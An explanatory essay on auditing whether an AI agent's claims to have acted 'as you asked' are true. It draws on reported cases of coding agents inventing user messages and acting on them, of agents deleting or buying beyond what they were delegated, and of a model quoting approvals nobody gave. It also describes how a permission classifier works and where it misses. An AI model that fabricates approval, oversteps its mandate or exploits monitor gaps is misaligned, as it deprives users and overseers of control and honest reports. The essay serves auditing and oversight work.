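# Checking from outside whether an AI agent's decision followed the user's guidance or the model's own reflex

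## What it means for a decision to follow the user's guidance

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. It can search, fill in forms, send messages and spend money. Agents usually end a task with a short report, often saying that they booked a flight or deleted a folder "as you asked". This is an attribution claim, the agent's own account of why it acted. Such claims matter most when something has gone wrong and someone must decide who is responsible. They are hard to check because the same order or booking can result from the user's instruction or from a habit the model acquired in training.

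Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to prefer the supplier that delivers faster. When toner runs low, the agent finds two offers, one from supplier A with delivery in two days and one from supplier B with delivery in five days at a slightly lower price. The agent orders from A and reports, "As you asked, I chose the faster one."

The choice fits the instruction, but that is weak evidence that the agent followed it, because the model might have picked A anyway. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured what shopping agents choose when given no preferences. Its mock shop showed eight products at a time to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the prompt described a customer with no particular requirements. The models still favoured some products over others. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch in 45% of trials and the other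 two models picked it in about 25%, while some brands of stapler never sold. With price, ratings and reviews held fixed, all three models favoured the top row of the page. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers can sway AI shoppers, found that at equal prices every model took the first-listed product at or near the highest possible rate. If supplier A is listed first, an observer should expect an order to A whether or not the office manager mentioned delivery.

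Philosophers make the same distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. A related possibility is central to Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that the reasons people act on cause their actions. A person can have two reasons for an act but act on only one, which in his view is the one that caused the act.

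### Four claims in one sentence

Stated guidance is what the user told the agent, in the conversation or in a standing file of preferences or rules. The reflex is what the model tends to choose, because of its training, when the user has given no guidance. The decision basis is whatever inputs and tendencies produced the decision, regardless of what the agent says afterwards. A decision basis need not be a reason in the human sense, so an investigator can look for one without settling whether language models have reasons.

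The report "As you asked, I chose the faster one" contains four claims, and each can be the point where it breaks:

- The user said it. This fails if the office manager never mentioned delivery and the agent reports a preference that nobody expressed.
- What the user said covered the action. This fails if the office manager had asked only for a comparison of suppliers and the agent placed an order. A preference for fast delivery bears on which supplier to use and gives no permission to buy.
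- It changed the decision. This fails if A stood first in the list and the model would have ordered from A without the instruction.
- The stated reason is true. This fails if A trades under the name Rapid Office and the model, prompted by the word "faster", went by the name and never compared delivery times. The instruction did change the decision in that case, but the agent's account of how it chose is false.

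*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a documented counterpart to the coverage failure. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The paper classifies 261 of 695 publicly reported incidents as cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had delegated. Because the count covers only reported incidents, it doesn't give a rate for ordinary use.

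An investigator also has to say which decision a claim is about, since one action can contain several. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent cancelling a reservation. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. The toner order likewise includes a supplier, a quantity and a shipping option, so "as you asked" may be true of the supplier but not of the forty cartridges.

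### The parts of an agent's run

A language model works from a limited stretch of text called the context window, which holds everything the model can take into account at that step apart from what it learned in training. The harness, the software around the model, assembles this text. For the purchasing agent, it would include a system prompt written by the operator (the business that deploys the agent), the office manager's messages, perhaps a file of preferences, and the results of earlier steps. The harness gives each passage a role label showing whether it came from the operator, the user, the model or a tool. Models learn in training to give these labels different weight, but text under any label can affect the choice.

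To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request such as an order for ten cartridges from supplier A. The harness executes the request and adds the result to the context window. Before acting, the model may write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that an investigator can sometimes read later. It may also hand part of the job to a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own context window. If a subagent compares suppliers, its context window contains the preference for fast delivery only if the main agent passed it on, possibly reworded.

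### Hard cases

If the instruction and the reflex would each have led the model to choose supplier A on its own, the choice is overdetermined. One view is that "as you asked" is then false, because the order would have gone to A without the office manager's instruction. But the model may well have compared delivery times because of the instruction, and it might have ordered from A even if A had been last in the list. These observations can both be correct, because the first is about whether the instruction changed this order and the second is about whether it would have prevailed over a contrary reflex. The office manager needs to know the latter for the next order, when the slower supplier may be listed first. Finding out requires repeated trials with altered inputs, because a single purchase can't show it.

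Guidance often leaves a choice open. If A and B both deliver in two days, a preference for speed does not decide between them, so the agent must choose on some other basis. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a guide to the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave, allows for such cases through a large set of defaults that users and developers can override. The model's own reflex is a legitimate basis for the choice. The agent may order from A, but it is wrong to say it did so "as you asked".

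An agent has to interpret vague guidance before acting on it. "Faster" could refer to the delivery date on the offer or to the supplier's record over past orders. The model settles on a reading by learned habit, so following the instruction involves something very like reflex. This isn't a fault in the agent, since anyone who acts on words relies on learned habits to interpret them. Unlike a habit of choice, a habit of interpretation is sensitive to the words of the guidance. If the office manager had asked for the cheaper supplier, the same habit of interpretation would have led to B, while a habit of taking the first offer would still have led to A. Whether the reading was fair is a matter of coverage.

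Sometimes the model is right not to follow the guidance. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) directs OpenAI's models to obey users and developers except where an instruction falls into certain categories that call for refusal or a safer form of help. For example, if A will ship only with a manager's authorisation and the office manager tells the agent to forge one, the agent might decline and order from B. That decision departs from the guidance and comes largely from training, so it is a reflex by the definition above, but nothing has gone wrong as long as the agent reports that it declined and why. The standard for a rightful refusal also changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision of the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, so an investigator has to judge a refusal by the edition in force when it happened.

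A decision may also be based on something other than the user's guidance or the model's reflex. The operator's system prompt may list A as the contract supplier, or A's web page may contain text telling visiting agents to order there, an attack known as prompt injection. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs with annotated causes, includes a run in which an instruction stored in the agent's memory is the main cause of a later disclosure. In another run, a tool result contained an injected instruction, but the agent carried on with the user's task, so the annotated cause is the user's request. An injected instruction in the record therefore does not prove that the agent acted on it.

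A user's message can also influence a decision without being guidance, if it only gave the agent information. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a family finance assistant that recommended a $1,000 ergonomic chair despite being configured for extreme frugality. The paper's method for scoring influence gave the highest score to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive gaming laptop had led to savings and extra income. If the scores are right, that report influenced the recommendation most, although the user never asked the assistant to be less frugal.

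### A matter of degree

In many decisions guidance and reflex both contribute, and the choice between them as the basis is artificial. The statistics that Allouah and colleagues used make this concrete. They fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in which each option *j* gets a score U_j, a weighted sum of features such as position on the page, price, rating and badges, plus a term for the product itself. The probability of choosing an option is then

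P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. With two options, only the difference between their scores matters. For Claude Sonnet 4 the top row was worth 1.224. If that weight carried over to a choice between two otherwise identical suppliers, it would by itself send about 77% of orders to the upper one. Now let the office manager's sentence add 1.0 to A's score for its speed, a figure invented for the illustration. The share rises to about 90%. The instruction and the position on the page have both contributed, and no single order reveals which of them "really" decided it. (The logit summarises choices. It does not describe the computation inside the model.)

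An instruction can also change how much weight an agent gives some factors while barely affecting others. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and less drawn to the shop's "Overall Pick" badge, but part of the position effect remained. Telling them only to ignore position did little. Yet when exactly one product met a stated budget, colour or brand, the newest of the models almost always found it. The office manager expressed a preference, which seems to leave more room for reflex than a requirement does.

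A model can fail to follow text in its context window. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tested a model that chose among tools after seeing percentages for how much the user liked each one. The study presented the percentages in four ways, including a strict version that ordered the model to take the highest. The model departed from the top-ranked tool in 61–87% of standard queries, although following the ranking was roughly three times as accurate. The model saw estimates of the user's taste rather than the user's own words, so the result may overstate how readily a model sets aside a plain instruction.

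*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) offers a mechanism for such failures in world action models, which turn a visual scene and an instruction into actions. Models that failed to follow an instruction still represented the correct target internally, but the signal was too weak to overcome a learned pull toward another object. Strengthening the signal redirected the behaviour, and so did moving the learned pull onto the correct target. The finding shows that a model can register an instruction and still act on its reflex, though it may not transfer to a purchasing agent built on a language model, which is a different kind of system.

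### What "from outside" can mean

How much of this an outsider can establish depends on their access, but the usual terms for access are inconsistent. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "black-box" for the ability to design inputs, submit them to a system and study the outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses it for access to only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour, and classes the deploying company's logs as "grey-box". For attribution claims, it is clearer to say whether the investigator can read records, rerun the model or examine its internals.

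An investigator who has only the records can look for the office manager's instruction and compare its wording with the order, but it is harder to establish what the decision was based on. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that nobody can tell from an agent's public posts whether it acted on its own or on private instructions, because some hidden instruction could have produced any post the agent writes unprompted. Seeing the instruction removes part of this uncertainty, but an agent that received the office manager's instruction and placed the order with A may still have chosen A by reflex.

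The records may be incomplete. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the assembled context window usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it. Records can also be accurate but not linked to each other. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent that buys a shirt after the user told it only to find one. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each hold a correct record, but none links the charge to the task.

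Cryptography can help investigators detect later tampering with records. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different fingerprint, so an investigator with a trustworthy copy of the original fingerprint can detect the change. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file was signed with that secret key and hasn't been altered since. Neither method ensures that the contents are true, so an agent's false report can still have a valid signature.

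An investigator who can rerun the model can do a counterfactual test by deleting the office manager's sentence or reversing the order of the suppliers and seeing whether the choice changes. The result may not reflect how the model made the original decision. A model can answer the same input differently on different runs, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may update it without notice between the incident and the investigation. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's position bias flipped from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced the preview with the official release, so a rerun on the official release would have measured a reflex that the preview did not have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) holds that repeated querying is straightforward and that its results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which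 is too strong a claim for past decisions.

Access to internals means access to the model's weights, which are its learned parameters, and its activations, which are the values it computes while processing a particular input. With this access, an investigator can look for the instruction inside the model and test whether changing its representation changes the choice, as the work on world action models did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the advantage with an invented case in which a financial assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The provider, which has access to internals, reaches its conclusion with high confidence, the deploying firm with medium confidence, and an outside regulator with low confidence. These confidence levels are part of the scenario and were not measured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also caution that internal techniques give indications of cause,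 not automatic proof. A provider with access to internals may still lack relevant records, such as the file in which the office manager wrote down the preference.

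## Whether the user said it

When an agent says it did something "as you asked," it is claiming that the user asked for it. Users can check this against what they know they typed and the transcript the harness keeps, but the transcript can contain instructions in the user's name that the user never gave. In some cases, the model wrote those instructions.

### Instructions nobody gave

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two such cases from January 2026. In one, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview an article he was drafting and list the five worst errors. The agent found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that he had written the message.

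In the other case, the agent failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked whether it should retry, then answered as if it were the user, with thanks, a remark about fares from Amsterdam to Johannesburg and a promise to look up the missing routes by hand. The transcript then contained an instruction to stop and a plan, neither of which came from Dwyer.

Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026) adds two cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote that an H100, an expensive processor for AI work, should be torn down too, then claimed the user had given that instruction. In the other, it asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's history), then treated its own question as the user's approval.

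Two users who left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor training runs saw something similar with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Between checks, with nobody at the keyboard, the agent wrote itself messages that began with "Human:". Some of these contained instructions to change how it monitored the run, and the agent followed them. Another user of Opus 4.6 saw an approval to commit code appear just after a notice that a background job had finished. When that user objected, the agent agreed that the message wasn't theirs and disregarded it. Dwyer's agent had insisted that its user wrote the message, so an agent's later account of who wrote a message is poor evidence.

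These anecdotes are documented, but they don't show how often the fault occurs. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months. He suspects that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If he is right, many harmless instances go unreported.

### One stream of text

The harness assembles the text and gives it to the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the office manager types that the agent should prefer the faster supplier, the harness puts a marker before the sentence to open a user's turn and another after it to close the turn. These markers are usually special tokens, entries in the model's vocabulary that ordinary typing should not be able to produce. The harness adds the marked sentence to the earlier text, followed by a marker that opens the model's turn.

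The model then continues the sequence one token at a time until it produces the marker that ends its turn. The result of any tool call is added after a tool marker, and the whole sequence goes back to the model.

The role label is therefore part of the text. The model has no separate channel that identifies who wrote a sentence, so it has to infer the speaker from the marker and any other evidence in the sequence. Training teaches it to treat text after a user marker as instructions and text after a tool marker as information. But its earlier training, on ordinary text, taught it to continue dialogues, including the human side of them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives an example from before developers introduced role labels, when a model that received the question "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?" A model can still write a plausible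 message from its user, but normally it produces the closing marker first and the harness stops it there.

### The harness or the model

A phantom instruction has three main explanations. The harness may attach the user's label to text that came from somewhere else. The model may write a user role marker in the middle of its own reply and then write the user's turn itself. Or the labels may be correct, but the model may mistake one of its own sentences for the user's.

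Dwyer at first thought the harness was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why the model so confidently attributed them to him. That confidence is weak evidence for his theory, though, since a model that misread a correct label could be just as confident. Some readers objected that the invented messages sound like a user, not like a model's reasoning. Others reported similar behaviour in other products, including ChatGPT's website, and Dwyer updated his article to say that several people doubted the harness theory.

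A harness can wrongly treat automated messages as user input. In mid-2026, Anthropic fixed a fault in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic calls from other services) as keyboard input. In auto mode, where the agent can take many actions without asking the user, such a message could approve a pending action. Anthropic also fixed a fault that prompted some background agents to resume work after every software update.

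Users can easily mistake a harness fault for a model fault. Willison (2026) reports that three faults in the harness, and none in the models, caused two months of complaints about the quality of Claude Code's work. One made the agent forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. None of the three faults concerned who had said what.

In the monitoring loops, the model seems to be at fault. It wrote the word "Human" in ordinary letters, so it produced no special token that would have made the harness stop it. A case from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows that both kinds of fault can occur in one session. The user who opened the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* was running Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor in May 2026. After the agent offered several options, a message choosing option B appeared, with a date,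 a time and the tag that Cursor puts around typed text, and the agent acted on it. Requests to continue an interrupted reply also kept appearing.

Cursor's staff confirmed two causes. The editor was adding the requests to continue even after the agent had finished a reply. The model was also echoing the tags that structure its prompt, and because Cursor did not neutralise them, they could be mistaken for a real user message. The invented choice of B fits the second cause.

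A harness fault may sometimes trigger a model fault. yurukusa (2026), an independent guide to Claude Code problems, describes a bug report in which Opus 4.8 invented both a tool's output and a user instruction after the harness had cancelled a batch of tool calls. The account is second-hand.

Dwyer's update also mentions that the fault seems to occur when a conversation approaches the limit of the context window. Two findings offer some indirect support. Ye and colleagues found that the later a passage comes in the sequence, the less strongly a model represents it as system text, even when it carries the system label. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. One agent slipped into the other's role in 5–70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, typically after seven or more turns.

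But seven turns may not come close to filling a context window, and an agent that begins to talk like its counterpart has not necessarily mistaken its own words for the counterpart's. Another, simpler explanation for the pattern is that long sessions contain more turns, so a fault with the same small chance of occurring at every turn would appear mostly in long sessions. To show that long contexts make the fault more likely, someone would have to measure its rate per turn at different context lengths.

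Three raw records would settle most individual cases: the user's input as the client application captured it, the model's output before the harness processed it, and the exact sequence, including role markers, that the harness sent to the model at the next step. The table below shows where the phantom sentence would appear under each explanation, with a separate entry for the case in which the harness writes the sentence itself.

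| Explanation | User's input | Model's raw output | Next sequence sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabels the model's text | Absent | Present, with no user marker before it | Under the user's label |
| The harness writes the message itself | Absent | Absent | Under the user's label |
| The model writes a role marker | Absent | Present, after a marker for a user's turn | Under either label, depending on how the harness handles the marker |
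| The model misreads correct labels | Absent | Present, with no user marker before it | Under the model's label |

Dwyer published screenshots, which show the conversation only after the harness has processed it. A reader can't tell from them whether the harness mislabelled "Please deploy" or the model misread it, so his cases remain unresolved. The company that runs the agent or the model usually holds the raw output and the assembled sequence, and an outside investigator has to ask for them.

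Anthropic has tried to reduce the problem without settling which explanation applies. In a mid-2026 release, it added an explicit statement to Claude Code's background notifications that no human input has occurred, to stop the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This addresses cases like the approval that followed a finished background job. But the statement is itself text in the stream, so it works only if the model takes it into account.

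### Measuring who the model takes to be speaking

Under the fourth explanation in the table, the label was correct and the model still obeyed its own sentence. It may have mistaken the sentence for the user's, or it may have represented the source correctly and acted on the sentence anyway. Even complete records can't distinguish these cases, because the outward behaviour is the same. Ye and colleagues tried to tell them apart with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations.

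A probe trained on ordinary conversations would not have worked. In those, text behind a user's marker nearly always also sounds like a user, so the probe could learn to recognise the style and ignore the marker. To avoid this, the researchers took 250 passages of neutral web text and made five copies of each, one under each role label: system, user, reasoning, reply and tool. Since the words were identical across the five copies, only the label could tell the probe which copy it was reading. They trained a separate probe at each layer of the model to predict the label from the activations at a single token. For a token *t* with activations h_t, they defined

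Userness(t) = P(user | h_t),

the probability that the probe assigns to the user's role. Userness therefore measures how closely the model's internal state at that token resembles the state that a user's label produces. It does not measure who wrote the text.

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The user's messages averaged 74% Userness with correct labels and 75% with every label deleted. The wording alone produced the internal pattern the probe had learned to associate with the label. When the researchers put the whole conversation under the user's label, the model's own replies still scored 1%.

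The pattern held across 200 real conversations and four models. Under the correct label, user-written text averaged between 84% and almost 100% Userness, depending on the model. Under a tool label, Userness should have dropped to nearly zero, but it stayed between 76% and 88%. The style of the text affected Userness much more than the label did.

Userness also predicted whether an agent would obey. In 1,000 trials, the agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send away a private file. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the text around it, which changed how strongly the command registered as the user's. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group of trials with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The relation held after the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed for the command. This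 is strong evidence that Userness captures something relevant to obedience, but weaker evidence that it causes obedience, because wording that raises Userness could also make a command more persuasive in some other way. A high score also doesn't guarantee obedience in a single case, since the agent ignored the command in about 30% of the trials in the top group.

The result makes misreading a credible explanation for Dwyer's cases. "Please deploy" sounds like a user, so it might register as the user's text even under the model's own label. On the paper's project page, Ye and colleagues give Claude's habit of acting on its own user-like messages as an example of role confusion without an attacker, but they did not measure it. They probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, none of them Claude. Their tests put user-like text under a tool label or no label, never under the model's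 own label.

It is also unclear how far training can make models treat text according to its role label. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ask whether current methods teach a model to tell roles apart or only to recognise familiar triggers. A role label in a log is evidence of where the harness placed a passage, but it does not establish who wrote the passage or which speaker the model attributed it to.

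### The relay problem

An instruction can also be wrongly attributed to the user when every label is correct. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses supplier A for the toner because A came first in the list, then tells a subagent, "Order ten cartridges from supplier A." In the subagent's context window, this message appears where a user's message normally would. The subagent places the order and reports that it did so as instructed, which is true of the message it received. The purchasing agent then tells the office manager that it ordered from A "as you asked".

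The main agent's reflex reaches the subagent as an instruction. An investigator who looks only at the subagent's session would find a message in the user's position that came before the order and asked for exactly that order. Everything in the session would support the claim that the order followed the user's guidance, even though that claim may be false.

The makers of Claude Code have begun to separate these cases. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a commentary on the release notes from May to July 2026, describes the new rules. A message that one session sends to another no longer carries the user's authority, and the receiving session refuses requests for permission that arrive this way. A main agent can still assign work to a subagent, but its message does not count as human approval. (Whether the assigned work stays within what the user allowed is a question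 of coverage, which a permission classifier can check at the moment of delegation.)

These rules make it harder for an agent to approve its own actions through a relay, but they do not give the subagent the office manager's original sentence. For that, the harness would have to pass on the message's provenance with the task. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* recommends recording where a message originated, whether a human was involved and which agent forwarded it, and linking this record to the tool calls that followed. An investigator could then trace the order back from the subagent to the main agent and see that the office manager had mentioned delivery speed but had not named a supplier.

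A record can also misattribute a user's message to an agent. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix for a bug in which Claude Code attributed a user's messages to the main agent when the user had typed them directly to a running subagent. An investigator relying on those labels would have wrongly concluded that the user never gave the instructions in those messages.

A relay can also run through another company's service. Aident's *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments* describes an agent that watched a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can comment on. The agent answered a reviewer's comment through the user's GitHub account. The answer then came back to the agent as a new comment from a person, and the agent began addressing that too. The user who reported the problem saw this happen four times in one session. GitHub recorded the account accurately, but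 an account name shows whose credentials were used to post a comment, not who wrote it.

Scheduled tasks are harder to classify. If the office manager wrote an instruction last month to reorder toner on the first of each month, it counts as stated guidance. But nobody is present when the task runs, so its arrival can't count as an answer to a question the agent has just asked.

### Matching claims to original messages

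An outsider can test whether the user gave an instruction, even without knowing how the model reached its decision. The simplest check is to look for each instruction the agent attributes to the user in the user's original messages, as recorded before the model saw them.

The investigator first lists the agent's attribution claims, both explicit ones, such as "as you asked", and implicit ones, such as going ahead with an action that required approval. For each claim, the investigator searches the input record for a supporting message from before the action, and notes whether one exists and whether it came from the user or another source, such as the main agent or a notification. In Dwyer's first case, the record would contain his request for the five worst errors and his later question about what the agent had done, with no instruction to deploy between them. That would refute the agent's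 claim "that was your message", whether the harness or the model was at fault.

The best place to make this record is the application in which the user types. It can log the sender, time and an identifier for each message as it is sent. A transcript that the harness writes later will include any earlier labelling errors. The agent may also be able to alter that transcript. Anthropic added a rule to auto mode that blocks Claude Code from tampering with its session transcripts. Storing the record in a tamper-evident form where the agent can't reach it removes that risk.

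According to an Anthropic release note, Claude Code can export usage data that includes the user's prompts but not the model's replies. This gives an investigator a list of inputs separate from the conversation. But the list contains whatever the harness classifies as a prompt, so it could have included webhook messages while Claude Code was treating them as keyboard input.

The user's turn can also contain, by design, text that the user never typed. On November 4, 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed Claude Code so that text attached to a prompt by a "mod", a kind of add-on, stays in the user's turn instead of being sent as a system message. An investigator who treats everything in that turn as the user's words would attribute the add-on's text to the user. With a record from the keyboard, the investigator could tell the two apart.

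Paraphrase is the most common difficulty. The office manager may have written "get it here quickly", which the agent reports as a request for the faster supplier. The claim is fair, but a search for the agent's exact words would find nothing. A person or another model comparing the two more loosely would accept the claim, but might also accept a preference the user never expressed. A very short reply, such as "Yes" or "B", means nothing without the question it answers, so the record has to include the agent's question, even though the agent's own text can't count as the user's instruction.

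When a conversation grows too long, the harness may replace earlier messages with a model-written summary, so the model may no longer see the user's original words. According to Anthropic, since October 30, 2026, Claude Code's desktop app and its extension for the VS Code editor summarise conversations of more than 200,000 tokens that the user leaves idle, and may use the summary when the user returns. Suppose the office manager had written, "Use A this time, because we're out of toner," and the summary says that the user prefers A. If the agent then orders from A again "as you asked", its explanation matches its context window but misrepresents the office manager's request. The investigator needs both the summary and the original messages to see where the qualification was lost.

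A match can also mislead because the model may never have received the message. Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code that silently dropped a message if the user sent it while the agent was working and the agent then reached its turn limit. A record of what the user typed would still contain the message, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had acted on it. Comparing that record with what the harness sent to the model would show that the message was missing.

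Stored memories are the hardest case. An agent may keep notes about its user between sessions, and the message behind a note may be months old or deleted. If the note has no link to its source, failing to find a message proves little. Sometimes no message ever existed. After several urgent orders from A, the agent might note that the office manager prefers A, then read this as an instruction in a later session. Even if the inference is correct, the office manager never said it, so an accurate report would describe the preference as the agent's own conclusion from past orders.

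## Whether what the user said covered the action

An instruction covers an action if, fairly read, it permits or requires it. The records may show that the office manager wrote to the purchasing agent about toner, but the message may not have allowed the agent to place an order, buy forty cartridges or open an account with a new supplier. Those steps are all relevant to the message because they could help the office manager get toner, but coverage is stricter than relevance. An agent that confuses the two will say "as you asked" about actions the user didn't request.

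Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, often with one copy on the programmer's machine and another on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Deleting branches is one way to clean them up, but the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

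In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster. The agent looked through the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had asked the agent to cancel a job but hadn't identified the one it picked, which could have belonged to someone else.

No instruction lists every step. "Order toner" also permits the agent to open the supplier's website and fill in the form, because these steps are necessary and nobody would object to them. Silence is weaker evidence of consent when a step is costly, hard to undo or affects other people, since a user who had thought of it would probably have wanted a say. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies a similar standard to coding agents, counting an action as serious misbehaviour if a reasonable user would probably not anticipate it and would strongly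 object to it. OpenAI attributes much of this misbehaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions as allowing anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited.

### Overstated authorization

An agent can also report a narrow instruction as broader than it was. Anthropic describes rare cases of this in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Through monitoring its staff's use of its models as well as its test runs, the company found that Fable 5.1 sometimes worked around restrictions to achieve some version of a user's goal, and that in some of these cases it overstated what the user had authorized. In one case, the model presented a user's brief instruction as a much fuller approval. In another, it quoted an approval that the user had never written, which a search of the user's messages would reveal.

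These workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That figure doesn't show how often the model overstates its permission when it has something to gain, because most responses presumably involve no restriction to get around, and automated monitoring counts only the cases it detects. Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 probably circumvents restrictions less often than the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 may be slightly more prone to distort a user's intent when it instructs subagents, although changes in Anthropic's safeguards and instructions could also explain that difference.

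To decide whether an instruction covered an action, an investigator therefore has to compare what the agent did with the user's own words, not with the agent's paraphrase of them.

### A check that leaves out the agent's explanation

Claude Code's auto mode makes this comparison before an action takes place. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block the action instead. Some actions skip the classifier because they can do little harm. These include reading a file and editing one inside the project folder, where the user can review the change later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including running shell commands, making web requests and launching subagents.

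The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's prose and the tools' output. In the first published version, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. The first stage gave only a yes or no and was biased toward blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage evaluated the same material with written reasoning and could overrule the first.

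Under its instructions, the classifier checks the action against a list of things to block, such as mass deletion or sending data outside the organisation, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user said. By default, it treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, which is the opposite of the permissive reading that OpenAI describes. It treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to start fixing. It also has to consider what a command would do, so an agent can't get a deletion through by putting it inside a harmless-looking script.

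The designers removed the agent's prose because it could lead the classifier to a bad decision. For instance, an agent might write that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. That sentence attributes the decision to the user, which is the claim the check is supposed to test, so accepting it as evidence would be circular.

Anthropic removed tool results from the classifier's input to guard against prompt injection, since a classifier can't follow planted instructions it never receives. As a result, if an agent deletes a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a search result or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for the protection against injection.

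When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed fewer overreaching actions than any other version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. This makes sense, because a classifier that can't see the user's words can judge whether an action is dangerous but not whether the user's words covered it.

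According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now also receives facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command might discard unsaved work. These facts help it work out what an action would do without relying on the agent's account of why the action is acceptable.

### How often the check fails

Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond its permission, all from its own employees' sessions. For a third set, it generated 1,000 attempts to leak data.

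| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Overreaching action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Leak allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless interruptions, but it also lets through some overreaching actions that the first stage would have stopped.

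A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases means about nine misses, which is too few for a precise estimate. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

or roughly 9% to 30%. Even that range assumes that the 52 cases are a random sample of overreaching actions. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. If the unnoticed cases are subtler, the true miss rate could be higher.

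In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but accepted a real sign of consent that did not cover it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Force-pushing was related to the request, but tidying a pull request doesn't obviously include rewriting history that colleagues may depend on. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as if it applied again.

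The classifier found evidence that looked like approval but didn't check whether it covered an action of that size. People make the same mistake when they search a transcript for permission and stop at the first message that mentions the subject. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

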